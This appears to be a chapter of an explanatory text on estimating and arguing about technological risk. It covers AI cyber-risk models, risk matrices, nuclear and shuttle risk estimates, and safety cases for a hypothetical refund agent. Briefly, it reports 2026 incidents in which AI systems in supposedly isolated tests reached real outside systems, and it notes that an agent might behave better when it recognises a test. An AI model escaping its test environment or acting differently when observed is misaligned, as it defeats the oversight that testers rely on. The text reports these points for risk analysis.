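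For the other eight scenarios, the researchers replaced the human experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they instructed to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. A human expert checked the results for implausible values. The researchers also ran the simulation on the ransomware scenario to compare its estimates with those of the nine human experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, and never more than 15 percent away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70 percent lower.

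Such gaps grow when the model multiplies the factors. If the simulated experts were 70 percent lower on all three quantities, the total would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 of the human figure, or about 37 times lower. The largest actual difference in the estimated increase in risk was more than tenfold. Close agreement on the probabilities therefore doesn't make the risk estimates agree, because the disagreement about quantities has a larger effect on the result. The comparison also doesn't show which group was closer to the truth.

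### What the cyber estimates refer to

In the last step, a computer draws a random value for each factor from one expert's stated range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times for all the experts. The result is a distribution of possible values for the average yearly harm. Its width reflects the experts' uncertainty about that average and does not include year-to-year variation in harm.

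The claim "we are 90 percent confident that the expected annual damage exceeds 1 billion dollars" is about average damage, so it does not mean that next year's damage has a 90 percent chance of exceeding 1 billion. If most of the expected damage comes from a catastrophe that happens once in 50 years, next year's damage will probably be well below the average. Murray and colleagues accept that a decision-maker might prefer to know the probability that harm will exceed a given amount. They also warn that their experts may not have allowed enough for rare catastrophes, which can contribute much of the expected harm.

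The models suggest that the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. The estimated risk fell in the scenarios of state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Part of the fall came from how the simulated experts expressed their uncertainty, not from AI. The baseline ranges had a long tail of high values that raised the average, while the simulated experts tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges, which lowered it.

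The models assume that attackers can use the AI system without any safeguards and that defenders do not improve their methods in response. Both assumptions raise the estimates, but the models also leave out rare catastrophes, which lowers them. It is hard to say which effect is larger. The nine scenarios cover only part of cyber crime, so their sum is not an estimate of the total.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, but they think the models can help with relative judgements, such as which defences to strengthen first. This is reasonable within one scenario if the same experts estimated every step. Comparisons between scenarios need more caution, because an error that lowers one estimate and leaves another unchanged can reverse their order. Even the direction of a modelled change can be doubtful, as with the apparent fall in espionage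 risk.

### The case for publishing uncertain numbers

Murray and colleagues advise people not to use the figures they publish, but argue that giving numbers still lets experts find out exactly where they disagree. Two specialists who both call a risk "significant" may think they agree when one has ten attackers in mind and the other a thousand. If they fill in the same model, each can see which of the other's estimates to challenge.

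Numerical estimates are also easier to refute. The methodology paper by Murray and colleagues gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage. If yearly records show no increase, something in the model is probably wrong, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" could be consistent with almost any record. The argument is sound, but the test is weaker than it appears for cyber crime, because victims conceal attacks and published sources give widely different values for the same statistic. The models also leave out improvements in defence, so a year without an increase could mean that the estimate was wrong or that defenders had adapted.

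The researchers tested whether a reviewer would notice bad inputs. They gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to check, after replacing three of them with false values and explanations, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, although it involved only one reviewer. It also shows a benefit of breaking a risk into steps. Few people could say whether 1 in 10,000 is right for the refund firm, but an experienced fraud investigator might well object to the 2 percent for reconciliation.

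People can repeat a number without repeating the advice not to rely on it, which is a reason to publish the range and the inputs with the result, as the firm should do with its own estimate. "Between 1 in 67,000 and 1 in 1,500, if deceiving the agent makes it no easier to escape reconciliation" is clumsier than "1 in 10,000", but it lets the reader see which assumption to question.

### From system aspects to a risk report card

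SaferAI studies a few scenarios in depth. Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth instead, arguing that an assessor rarely has the resources for both and that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is better than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

The adaptation of probabilistic risk assessment for AI differs from the original because an AI system does not divide neatly into parts. An engineer can estimate the reliability of a power grid from the failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers, but a neural network has no components with known failure rates, and its developers may change its behaviour with each new version. The assessor therefore starts from four kinds of "aspect": what the system can do, what it knows, what its surroundings enable it to do, and which parts of life it can affect. A workbook guides the assessor from these broad categories to specific hazards.

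To find hazards, the assessor takes one aspect at a time, imagines it at the highest level plausible for that system, and asks what new harm would become possible if everything else stayed the same. For the refund agent, the assessor might ask what could happen if its access to the payment system also let it change a customer's bank details. The assessor looks for harm from both incompetence, such as misreading a complaint, and competence, such as carrying out a fraudster's instructions perfectly. The assessor also checks for aspects that are dangerous only in combination.

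The assessor then traces the steps from each hazard to the people it could harm, and estimates how severe the harm would be and how likely. Wisakanto and colleagues think that precise probabilities are unrealistic for new systems with little or no history, so they use broad bands, which may each cover a factor of ten. Reference tables with concrete examples help different assessors to apply the bands in the same way. Murray and colleagues describe the result as a ten-level risk matrix, with severity ranging from marginal to globally catastrophic, and give the formula for likelihood:

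P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

For the refund agent, the first probability is 1, because the firm gave it the ability to issue refunds. Successful misuse has a probability of 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 a year and leads to ruinous harm 2 percent of the time, so the annual probability of ruinous harm is again 1 in 10,000. The first probability matters more for a general-purpose system, which may have dangerous abilities that testers failed to draw out.

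The workbook records the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate, and combines the estimates into a report card. Wisakanto and colleagues intend decision-makers to read the card alongside other evidence and their own criteria for accepting risk. They acknowledge that nobody can list every way in which AI could cause harm, so the assessor has to add to the workbook's example hazards. They also note that the method analyses any one path to harm in less detail than a specialised study would. SaferAI's researchers add that the method offers a systematic but potentially overwhelming choice of scenarios.

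A broad band is less misleading than a precise figure that nobody can justify, but it can still overstate what the assessor knows. Even if the errors are independent, the top of the 90 percent range for the refund fraud is 45 times the bottom, so the range doesn't fit in a band that spans a factor of ten. The estimate of 1 in 10,000 could also fall exactly on the border between two such bands, and an assessor who has to pick one should record that the other is nearly as plausible.

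### What risk matrices lose

A risk matrix is a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a score or a colour that shows how urgent the risk is. Risk matrices are popular because they are quick to fill in and read, but they can rank risks in the wrong order.

Suppose the refund firm is comparing two further risks, a software fault that pays refunds twice and a scam with fake coupons.

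| Risk | Probability in a year | Likelihood band | Loss | Severity band | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double payment | 0.9 percent | 0.1 to 1 percent | 900,000 dollars | 100,000 to 1 million dollars | 8,100 dollars |
| Coupon scam | 1.1 percent | 1 to 10 percent | 110,000 dollars | 100,000 to 1 million dollars | 1,210 dollars |

The two risks are in the same severity band, and the coupon scam is in a higher likelihood band. Any matrix that gives higher scores to higher bands will therefore rank the scam above the double payment. But the scam is only slightly more likely, and the double payment would cost eight times as much, so its expected loss is nearly seven times as high.

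In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that such reversals are a general weakness of these grids. When the more likely risks tend to be less severe, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Many sets of risks have this pattern, since small losses are usually more common than disasters.

The scores in a risk matrix are ordinal, meaning they give the order of the levels but not the distances between them. A severity of 3 is worse than a 2, but it may be twice as bad or a hundred times as bad. Multiplying the scores can therefore give arbitrary results. With levels numbered 1, 2 and 3, a risk that scores 2 for both likelihood and severity gets 4, while one that scores 1 for likelihood and 3 for severity gets 3. Renumbering the top level from 3 to 5 raises the second risk's result to 5 and moves it ahead of the first, although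 neither risk has changed.

Ratings also cannot show how risks add up. An assessor may rate a hundred separate hazards "low" because each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm in a year. If the hazards are independent, the chance that at least one causes such harm in that year is about 10 percent. A matrix is less misleading if its bands have numerical limits and the assessor keeps the original estimates, because anyone can then use them to compare or combine risks.

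### A proof about a scoring tool

Some researchers have tried to make scoring more reliable by proving theorems about the scoring rules. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) complain that assessors often interpret the same evidence differently and cannot retrace how they reached a conclusion. In their framework, an assessor inspects specified files in an AI project and scores each security control from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). Fixed rules then convert the scores into a level from 0 to 3 for each known method of attack, where a higher level means the attack is more feasible.

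The researchers used an automated solver to check four properties of these rules:

- Every result stays on the scale from 0 to 3.
- Every possible set of scores produces a result.
- The rules apply in the intended order of priority.
- Strengthening a control never makes an attack appear more feasible.

They divided the four properties into 302 statements and had the solver search for a counterexample to each. It found none. Because the scores can take only a limited number of values, the search covered every combination and amounts to a proof.

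The theorem has practical value because, if the fourth property failed, a company could improve its rating by removing a safeguard. But the proof concerns the rules, and a security rating also depends on the scores that assessors enter. When two assessors independently scored 15 controls in each of two projects, they gave the same score in 60 percent of the 30 cases and were within one level in all but one. In that case, which concerned scanning for vulnerabilities in a program called KServe, one assessor gave 0 and the other 2. The rules are valid for either score, so they cannot determine which is right.

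The scores also cover only part of each project's security. The full framework has 62 controls, but Huang and colleagues scored only 15, because public files seldom show whether a company rehearses its response to an attack or checks its suppliers. They gave every attack the same level of impact because they could not tell from the files how people use the software. They state that the resulting levels are not probabilities and do not predict how often attacks will happen. They also add up the levels, weighted by impact, into a summary index, but they call it a heuristic and give priority to the number of attacks at each level.

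People also have to decide which controls count as protection against which attacks. Huang and colleagues used the same evidence to compare three ways of combining the controls. KServe's summary index was 198 under their original rules, 192 under more permissive rules that let any relevant control stand in for the others, and 324, the worst possible value, under strict rules that required all of them. All five projects in the study scored 324 under the strict rules, even when the researchers raised up to eight controls to full strength.

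A sensible scoring tool needs all four properties, but they are far from sufficient to make it informative. A rule that always gives the worst rating can satisfy all four, because its ratings stay on the scale, every input gets a rating, no other rule takes priority over it, and no improvement makes the rating worse. The matrix that ranked the coupon scam above the double payment would also satisfy the fourth property, because raising a risk's likelihood or severity never lowers its score.

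## How far can a risk estimate be trusted when it cannot be checked?

The refund firm will probably never find out whether its estimate of a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of ruinous fraud was right. If the estimate is correct, the chance of running the agent for ten years without such a fraud is 99.9 percent. If the true risk is 1 in 100 a year, the chance is still 90 percent. Ten years without a fraud would therefore favour the lower figure by only 1.1 to 1. A fraud in the first year would favour the higher figure by 100 to 1, but the firm would already have lost the 10 million dollars.

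Forecasts of common events can be checked against what happens. If it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain, the forecaster is well calibrated, and a year of forecasts is enough to show it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, give the example of horse racing, where the odds at the start are subjective judgements yet match the results remarkably well over many races. But people who set odds see the results of thousands of races. The analysts whose work Lewis and colleagues were reviewing had to estimate the chance of a core melt, which had never happened in an American light-water power reactor.

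Risk estimates for rare events can be judged only by indirect evidence. This includes how well the same people predict events that are common enough to check, whether separately built models agree, how much the estimate changes when an assumption changes, and what later incidents show. Later events partly tested disputed estimates for nuclear power and the space shuttle.

### The Reactor Safety Study

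In 1957 an American government report gave an upper bound on the damage from a large reactor accident but no probability, because nobody thought it possible to estimate one. By the early 1970s, engineers had fault trees and event trees, but according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission, still asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

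The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, took three years and about 70 person-years of work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the regulation of reactors, published it. The study estimated that a person living near a reactor had a 1 in 5 billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. The corresponding figures were 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles and 1 in 2 million for lightning. The study put the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at a factor of about 5 in either direction.

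The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Lewis and colleagues, who reviewed the study, counted some 300 reactor-years of commercial experience with the largest reactors, all without a melt. From that record, one can conclude by the rule of three only that the rate is below about 1 in 100. Supporting 1 in 20,000 from experience alone would take 60,000 reactor-years, or 600 years with 100 reactors. One of the reviewers, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that fault trees and event trees could ever give high confidence in a figure well below the limit set by experience.

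The NRC had set up the review after a congressman expressed misgivings about the study, and it chose both critics and defenders of the study as members. They accepted the method, writing that fault trees and event trees are just an implementation of logic. The study had used them to work out the course of many accidents and which kinds mattered most, and it was still the most complete picture of reactor accidents that anyone had.

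The reviewers rejected the study's claimed precision. They found its error bounds "greatly understated", partly because the data were thin and some of the statistical methods were wrong. The study had also dealt poorly with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several components at once. Other faults made the estimates too high. For example, the analysts could not quantify how well people improvise in an emergency, so they gave operators no credit for it. The reviewers could not tell which errors were larger, so they could not say whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low.

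Lewis, the chairman, confirmed this in a television interview, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. When the interviewer asked whether the findings might be right even though nobody could measure whether they were, Lewis replied, "That's exactly right." *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, by the contractor Science Applications, Inc., concluded that the study's results were most likely 12 times too high and its error bars too small by a factor of 13. Both reviews found the stated uncertainty too narrow. They differ on whether anyone could know the direction of the error, and no operating record could settle that at the time.

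In January 1979 the NRC (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, which readers had used to argue that reactors were safe. It said it did not regard the study's numerical estimate of overall risk as reliable. But it told its staff to keep using the study's method to compare accident sequences and designs where the data were adequate.

Two months later, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened as intended and then failed to close, so cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal. Much of the core melted. The President's Commission that investigated found that equipment failures, poor training and mistaken decisions by the staff had turned what should have been a minor incident into a serious accident.

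The study had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this finding. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the NRC's historian, the accident revived support for the method. Official inquiries called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman considered it important for licensing, new designs and inspections.

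The accident tested the scenarios better than the numbers. If a core melt had a 1 in 20,000 chance per reactor-year, the chance of one in 300 reactor-years was about 1.5 percent. At the top of the study's stated range, which was five times higher, it was about 7 percent. An accident this early is some evidence that the estimate was too low, but one event is not enough to determine by how much. It is even weaker evidence about the 1 in 5 billion figure, which also depended on how much radiation would escape and whom it would reach.

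### The space shuttle

The shuttle provides a clearer numerical test because it flew often and failed twice. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the breakup of the shuttle Challenger in January 1986. He wrote in *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), an appendix to the commission's report, that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

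The range safety officer, who was responsible for protecting people on the ground, had based his estimate on the record of earlier rockets. Of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. After allowing for early flights of new designs and the extra care NASA took with a crew on board, he thought a failure rate below 1 in 100 might be achievable. Feynman found no comparable basis for the managers' figure.

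Shuttles flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011, and two of them, Challenger and Columbia, ended in the loss of the vehicle and crew.

| Assumed chance of loss per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights before Challenger | Chance of at least two losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 79 percent | 39 percent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98 percent | About 1 in a million |

The full record is strong evidence against the managers' estimate and fits the engineers' estimate well, but the record before Challenger gave little basis for choosing between them. Anyone choosing in 1985 had to look at how people had arrived at the two figures, and the engineers' figure was already better by that test.

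Damage on earlier flights was also a warning. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals between sections of the booster rockets, but managers were reassured because those flights had returned safely. In one case the gas had burned a third of the way through a seal, and managers described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all. The erosion was a reason to distrust the risk estimate because it showed that something was happening that nobody understood. A near miss can therefore reveal an error in a risk model long before there have been enough disasters to measure how often they happen.

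### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculated risk is the risk on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe, A for "the argument is sound" and ¬A for "the argument is flawed". The laws of probability then give

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

A risk report gives only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is, then the overall probability of catastrophe, P(X), is just over one in a million. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

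For the refund firm, P(X | A) is 1 in 10,000. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the risk model is wrong, and that the yearly risk is 1 in 50 if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001095

The risk is about 11 in 10,000, and more than 90 percent of it comes from the second term. The risk would rise to 1 in 50 if, for example, attackers deceived the agent 40 percent of the time instead of 5 percent and escaped reconciliation 50 percent of the time instead of 2 percent.

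Error rates in other fields give a rough idea of how often arguments are flawed. One study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of them if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. That is a lower limit on the share of flawed papers, since many flaws do not lead to a retraction. Hospital staff, who have strong reason to be careful, give the wrong dose in roughly 1 to 2 percent of drug administrations. The firm's model contains three guesses and has had no independent review, so 5 percent may be too low an estimate of the chance that its argument is flawed.

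Ord and colleagues divide the possible errors into three kinds: the background theory is inadequate, the model leaves out something that matters, or the arithmetic is wrong. The second kind can occur even in a hard science, among experts who know that the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The explosion was 15 megatons, and they had expected 4 to 8.

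Their main example comes from particle physics. Before a collider started up at Brookhaven in New York, physicists considered whether it could create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more strange matter. An influential analysis put the chance below 2 in a billion per year. The argument has about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be about 0.3 percent, over a million times the calculated risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites an even smaller figure from Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on the safety of a later collider and spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No physicist's reasoning is reliable enough to show that the actual risk is that small.

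The Brookhaven argument turned out to have a gap. It relied partly on the survival of the Earth and other bodies through billions of years of natural collisions. But if the Earth had not survived, nobody would be here to observe that, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this when the collider had been running for five years. They repaired the argument and bounded the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, which was below the original bound. Ord and colleagues use the case to show that experts miss flaws. It also shows that a flawed argument for safety can have a true conclusion, which is a reason not to set P(X | ¬A) too high.

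One objection is that P(¬A) and P(X | ¬A) are themselves guesses, so the formula seems to replace a careful estimate with the beliefs of whoever applies it. If the firm chose 1 percent and 1 in 200 for them, the total would be about 1.5 in 10,000, but if it chose 20 percent and 1 in 10, the total would be about 200 in 10,000.

Ord and colleagues reply that even crude guesses can change how one sees a very small number. Anyone who leaves out the second term is also guessing, by treating it as zero. If the chance of error is 5 percent, the firm's original figure accounts for at least half of the risk only if the risk when the model is wrong is below about 1 in 500, and the firm has no evidence that it is.

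They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and the report's figure of one in a billion should be taken at face value, the remaining 10 percent chance that they are right raises the estimate to about one in 10 million. The estimate rises because it starts so close to zero that almost any alternative is higher, whereas an estimate of 10 percent would barely change.

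This reply is a good reason not to treat a tiny number as the risk, but it does not make 11 in 10,000 a measurement. The firm should report that figure as the result of two stated assumptions. Reducing the chance of error is more useful. Suppose a second team builds a separate model, also gets 1 in 10,000, and has an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong. The probability that both models are wrong is then only 0.25 percent, and the total falls from 11 to about 1.5 in 10,000. But if both teams use the firm's figure of 2 percent for reconciliation, a mistake in that figure can make both models wrong, and the second model adds little.

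### Forecasts of AI-enabled biological risk

No one can yet check an estimate of how likely AI is to cause a pandemic, but some related predictions can be checked sooner. In a study published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. It asked them to estimate the yearly chance that people will cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic that kills more than 100,000.

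The median expert put this chance at 0.3 percent. When the institute asked the experts to suppose that a language model could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems, the median rose to 1.5 percent. It fell to 0.4 percent when they also assumed safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

Most of the experts did not expect a model to reach that level before 2030. Further testing indicated that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it in April 2025, within months of the survey. This was the only part of the forecast that anyone could check quickly, and most of the experts were wrong about it by years.

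The experts' error about timing changes which of their risk estimates applies. A reader who took 0.3 percent as the current risk, because the experts expected the dangerous capability to be years away, would have been using the wrong figure almost from the day of publication. By the experts' own estimate, the risk was five times higher, at 1.5 percent, unless the safeguards were in place. The error doesn't show that 1.5 percent is too low. The experts may know a great deal about epidemics even if they know little about the pace of AI, and a high score on a test does not show how much a model helps someone in a real laboratory.

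### Hazards missing from the model

Completeness uncertainty is doubt about whether an assessment has left out a way harm could occur. Lewis and colleagues thought that an event tree could never be complete in a mathematical sense, and that an analyst could at most show with reasonable assurance that the omissions are small. They doubted that the reactor study had shown this for fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people, all of which it had treated as negligible.

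For AI, the lists of scenarios are shorter and newer. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, and that frameworks for anticipating misuse are immature.

Several incidents in 2026 showed how a risk assessment can omit a whole class of events. AI systems in supposedly isolated tests reached real systems outside the test environment. A risk model usually treats a test as a source of evidence or a safeguard. If the model starts with the system's release, it has no branch for harm during testing, so the estimate implicitly gives such harm a probability of zero, and more precise values for the other branches would not have corrected this.

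The refund firm could make the same mistake. Its 3,000 test conversations were supposed to use a copy of the payment system. If a forgotten setting had connected the test to the real payment system, the agent could have paid out real money before the firm decided whether to launch it. The event tree omits this possibility because it starts with an organised attack on a working service.

After such an incident, analysts can add the missing branch and estimate its probability. They should also raise their estimate for Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category of unlisted scenarios, because one has now occurred. This applies even if the incident did little damage and engineers quickly fixed its cause.

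### Partial checks on AI risk models

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) draw on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They note that flood models can be compared with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and records of near misses are poor. Nobody can show that such a model is valid without the outcomes it is meant to help prevent. This criticism comes from inside the field, since the paper's co-authors include Murray and Wisakanto, who each led the development of a method for estimating AI risk.

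Even for cyber crime, which has the most data, incident records are of limited help because they seldom show whether the attacker used AI. Measuring how much AI adds to the risk will also become harder, because it requires knowing what attackers achieve without AI, and fewer of them will be working without it.

The participants did not agree on a standard of validation, but they identified several partial checks. One is sensitivity analysis, changing an input to see how far the result moves. An error in an input matters little if even a large change barely moves the result, but nobody should rely on a single figure if the conclusion reverses within the input's plausible range. A related check is to rank the inputs by how much each contributes to the result and see whether the ranking stays the same when different experts supply the estimates. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model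 can pass both checks and still misrepresent the world. In the refund firm's model, varying the three inputs would never reveal the corrupt employee who approves the refunds himself.

Analysts can also vary how the inputs depend on each other, but this soon becomes laborious. A model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be dependent, and a model with ten inputs has 45. Most current models treat the inputs as independent, but Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified. For instance, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it from defenders. Jackson and colleagues also doubt that adding detail always improves a model, because every added input needs an estimate and the data are already poor.

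Another check is to build several models with different structures and compare their results. The workshop came close to a consensus that the field needs more than one model. If the results agree, confidence increases, and if they differ, the difference shows which assumption matters. Models that give different estimates of the total damage may still show that the same one of three defences is best, which may be all a decision-maker needs to know.

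The paper compares this with weather forecasting, where statisticians combine models and give more weight to those that have predicted well. The comparison is only partly apt, because weather models can be weighted on thousands of past forecasts and AI risk models have no such record. Their weights are therefore another judgement, and the models may agree only because the modellers consulted the same experts or read the same papers. Models that use simulated experts, as in SaferAI's study of cyber attacks, have a further problem. Jackson and colleagues describe a circularity in which language models help to estimate the risks of language models and may share a blind spot about those risks.

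The most direct check is to test one step of the risk model by experiment. Researchers can give some novices access to an AI system, withhold it from others, and compare how many in each group complete a hacking task. The result can contradict the model's estimate for that step, even if nobody can observe the final harm. The refund firm could similarly submit forged return records to its own staff. If staff accepted half of the forgeries, the firm would know that its 2 percent estimate was wrong for organised fraud, without waiting for a real attack.

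The workshop participants suggested that many current estimates may be lower bounds, because any set of scenarios is incomplete. But the sum over a few scenarios is a lower bound on the total risk only if the estimates for those scenarios are not too high, and models that ignore improvements in defence may well overstate the risk. A lower bound can help to decide which risk to reduce first, but showing that the total is below a safety threshold requires an upper bound.

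Jackson and colleagues also want modellers to keep a list of assumptions, with the evidence for each and how confident they are in it. Modellers would then revise the estimate when a new attack or a more capable AI system appeared, or when an assumption failed, rather than wait for a scheduled review. The refund firm's list would include the claim that reconciliation catches organised fraudsters as reliably as ordinary mistakes. The first report of forged return records at another retailer would give the firm reason to revise its estimate that day.

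## What does a safety case add to tests and estimates?

A safety case supplies the reasoning that connects evidence to a decision. The refund firm has a proof about its guard, a clean record in 3,000 test conversations and an estimate of the risk of fraud. Somebody still has to explain why this evidence is enough to justify a launch, and a safety case puts that explanation in writing so that others can look for flaws in it.

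*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Aerospace, car making and healthcare have since adopted them, and British regulations of 1992 require them for offshore installations. Engineers often draw a safety case's argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and branches leading down through narrower claims to evidence such as test logs and inspection records.

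### A safety case for the refund agent

The firm first has to define "acceptably safe". Suppose its directors will tolerate up to 100 wrong refunds a year to ordinary customers and a yearly chance of up to 1 in 1,000 of losing 10 million dollars to fraud, but no single refund above 500 dollars. The top claim is then that the agent will stay within these limits for a year of 50,000 conversations, with the current payment system and staff. Three subclaims support it.

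| Subclaim | Evidence | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| No single refund exceeds 500 dollars. | The proof about the guard | The agent can reach the payment system only through the guard. |
| Ordinary customers get at most 100 wrong refunds a year. | 3,000 clean test conversations, which give an upper bound of 50 a year at 95 percent confidence | The test conversations resemble real ones, and the graders notice wrong refunds. |
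| The yearly chance of ruinous fraud is at most 1 in 1,000. | The risk model's estimate of 1 in 10,000 | Daily reconciliation catches organised fraudsters as reliably as it catches ordinary mistakes. |

A reviewer who reads the last row can object that forged documents that deceive the agent may also deceive the staff. A stated reason to doubt part of the case, such as this one, is called a defeater. The firm's records of ordinary mistakes can't rule it out. If the yearly chance of ruin is 1 in 400 as a result, the subclaim is false.

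The firm could test its staff with forged documents, or it could have the guard enforce the daily limit of 10,000 dollars. With the guard enforcing the limit, thieves would need 1,000 days to take 10 million dollars, however gullible the staff were, and the subclaim about ruinous fraud would rest mainly on a proof. But the case would need a new premise, that the guard's running total survives a restart. The directors would also have to decide whether they could tolerate losing 3.65 million dollars in a year, which their original limits did not address.

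The firm's three pieces of evidence contained no errors, but there was a weakness in how the firm used one of them. That weakness is easier to find when the assumption appears beside the estimate that depends on it.

### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby were among the first to propose structured safety cases, and they have since developed a stricter version called Assurance 2.0. In many older cases, the subclaims only make the claim above them plausible. In Assurance 2.0, the steps should be deductive where possible, meaning that if the subclaims are true, the claim above them must be true.

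Subclaims alone seldom achieve this. The author therefore adds a side-claim, which states the conditions under which the step is valid. If A, B and C are the refund agent's three subclaims and T is the top claim, the step is

If A, B, C and S are true, then T is true.

As T is worded, S adds little, because the three subclaims almost restate the three limits. S becomes important if T is the broader claim that the agent is safe to launch, because S then has to state that the three limits are the right ones and cover every serious way in which the agent could do harm. An agent could tell one customer another customer's home address without breaking any of them. S therefore needs its own support, such as a hazard analysis by people who know how refund systems fail.

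At the bottom of the tree, Bloomfield and Rushby separate a measurement from the useful claim drawn from it. The firm's graders found no wrong refunds in 3,000 test conversations, and the firm would like to know that the agent makes at most one wrong refund in 1,000 real ones. To get from the first to the second, it has to make four assumptions, each of which can have a defeater attached: that its graders are competent, that the test customers are typical, that it will launch the version it tested, and that the agent does not behave better when it recognises a test.

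The method also involves checking how well the evidence distinguishes a claim from its denial. Suppose the agent makes a wrong refund either once in 10,000 conversations or once in 1,000. A clean record over 3,000 conversations has a 74 percent chance at the lower rate and a 5 percent chance at the higher one, so it favours the lower rate by about 15 to 1. If the graders miss half of all wrong refunds, the chances become 86 and 22 percent, and the same record favours the lower rate by only about 4 to 1.

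For every defeater, the author must either refute it with further evidence, change the system or the claim, or record it as a residual doubt small enough to accept. Bloomfield and Rushby want the finished case to be indefeasible, meaning no credible new information would overturn it. This is a useful aim when searching for defeaters, but nobody can confirm that a case has reached it, because that would require knowing what people will discover later.

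### Why a deductive case is not a proof of safety

Anyone can make an argument deductive by adding a premise. For example, "The agent is polite, so it is safe" becomes valid with the extra premise that polite agents are safe. This doesn't make the conclusion more credible, but it moves all the doubt into the premises, where a reader can see that the added one is implausible.

Doubts about the premises also add up. If dᵢ is the probability that premise i is false, then the probability of the conclusion satisfies

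P(T) ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

If a conclusion follows from four premises, each 95 percent likely to be true, it is at least 80 percent likely. With twenty such premises, this minimum falls to zero, and even if the premises are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only 36 percent. The conclusion may still be true when a premise is false, but the case no longer gives a reason to believe it. A long safety case can therefore give much less assurance than any one of its steps.

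A proof about the guard also has premises, but most of them concern a small program that engineers can inspect. The premises of the safety case include a guess about fraudsters and a decision by the directors about how much loss to tolerate. More evidence could improve the guess, but the directors' decision is a value judgement, and the conclusion depends on it even if the deduction is valid. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore present the assurance case as an aid to whoever decides whether to put a system into service, and as a way for others to challenge it.

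### The Nimrod accident and confirmation bias

In September 2006 a British Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

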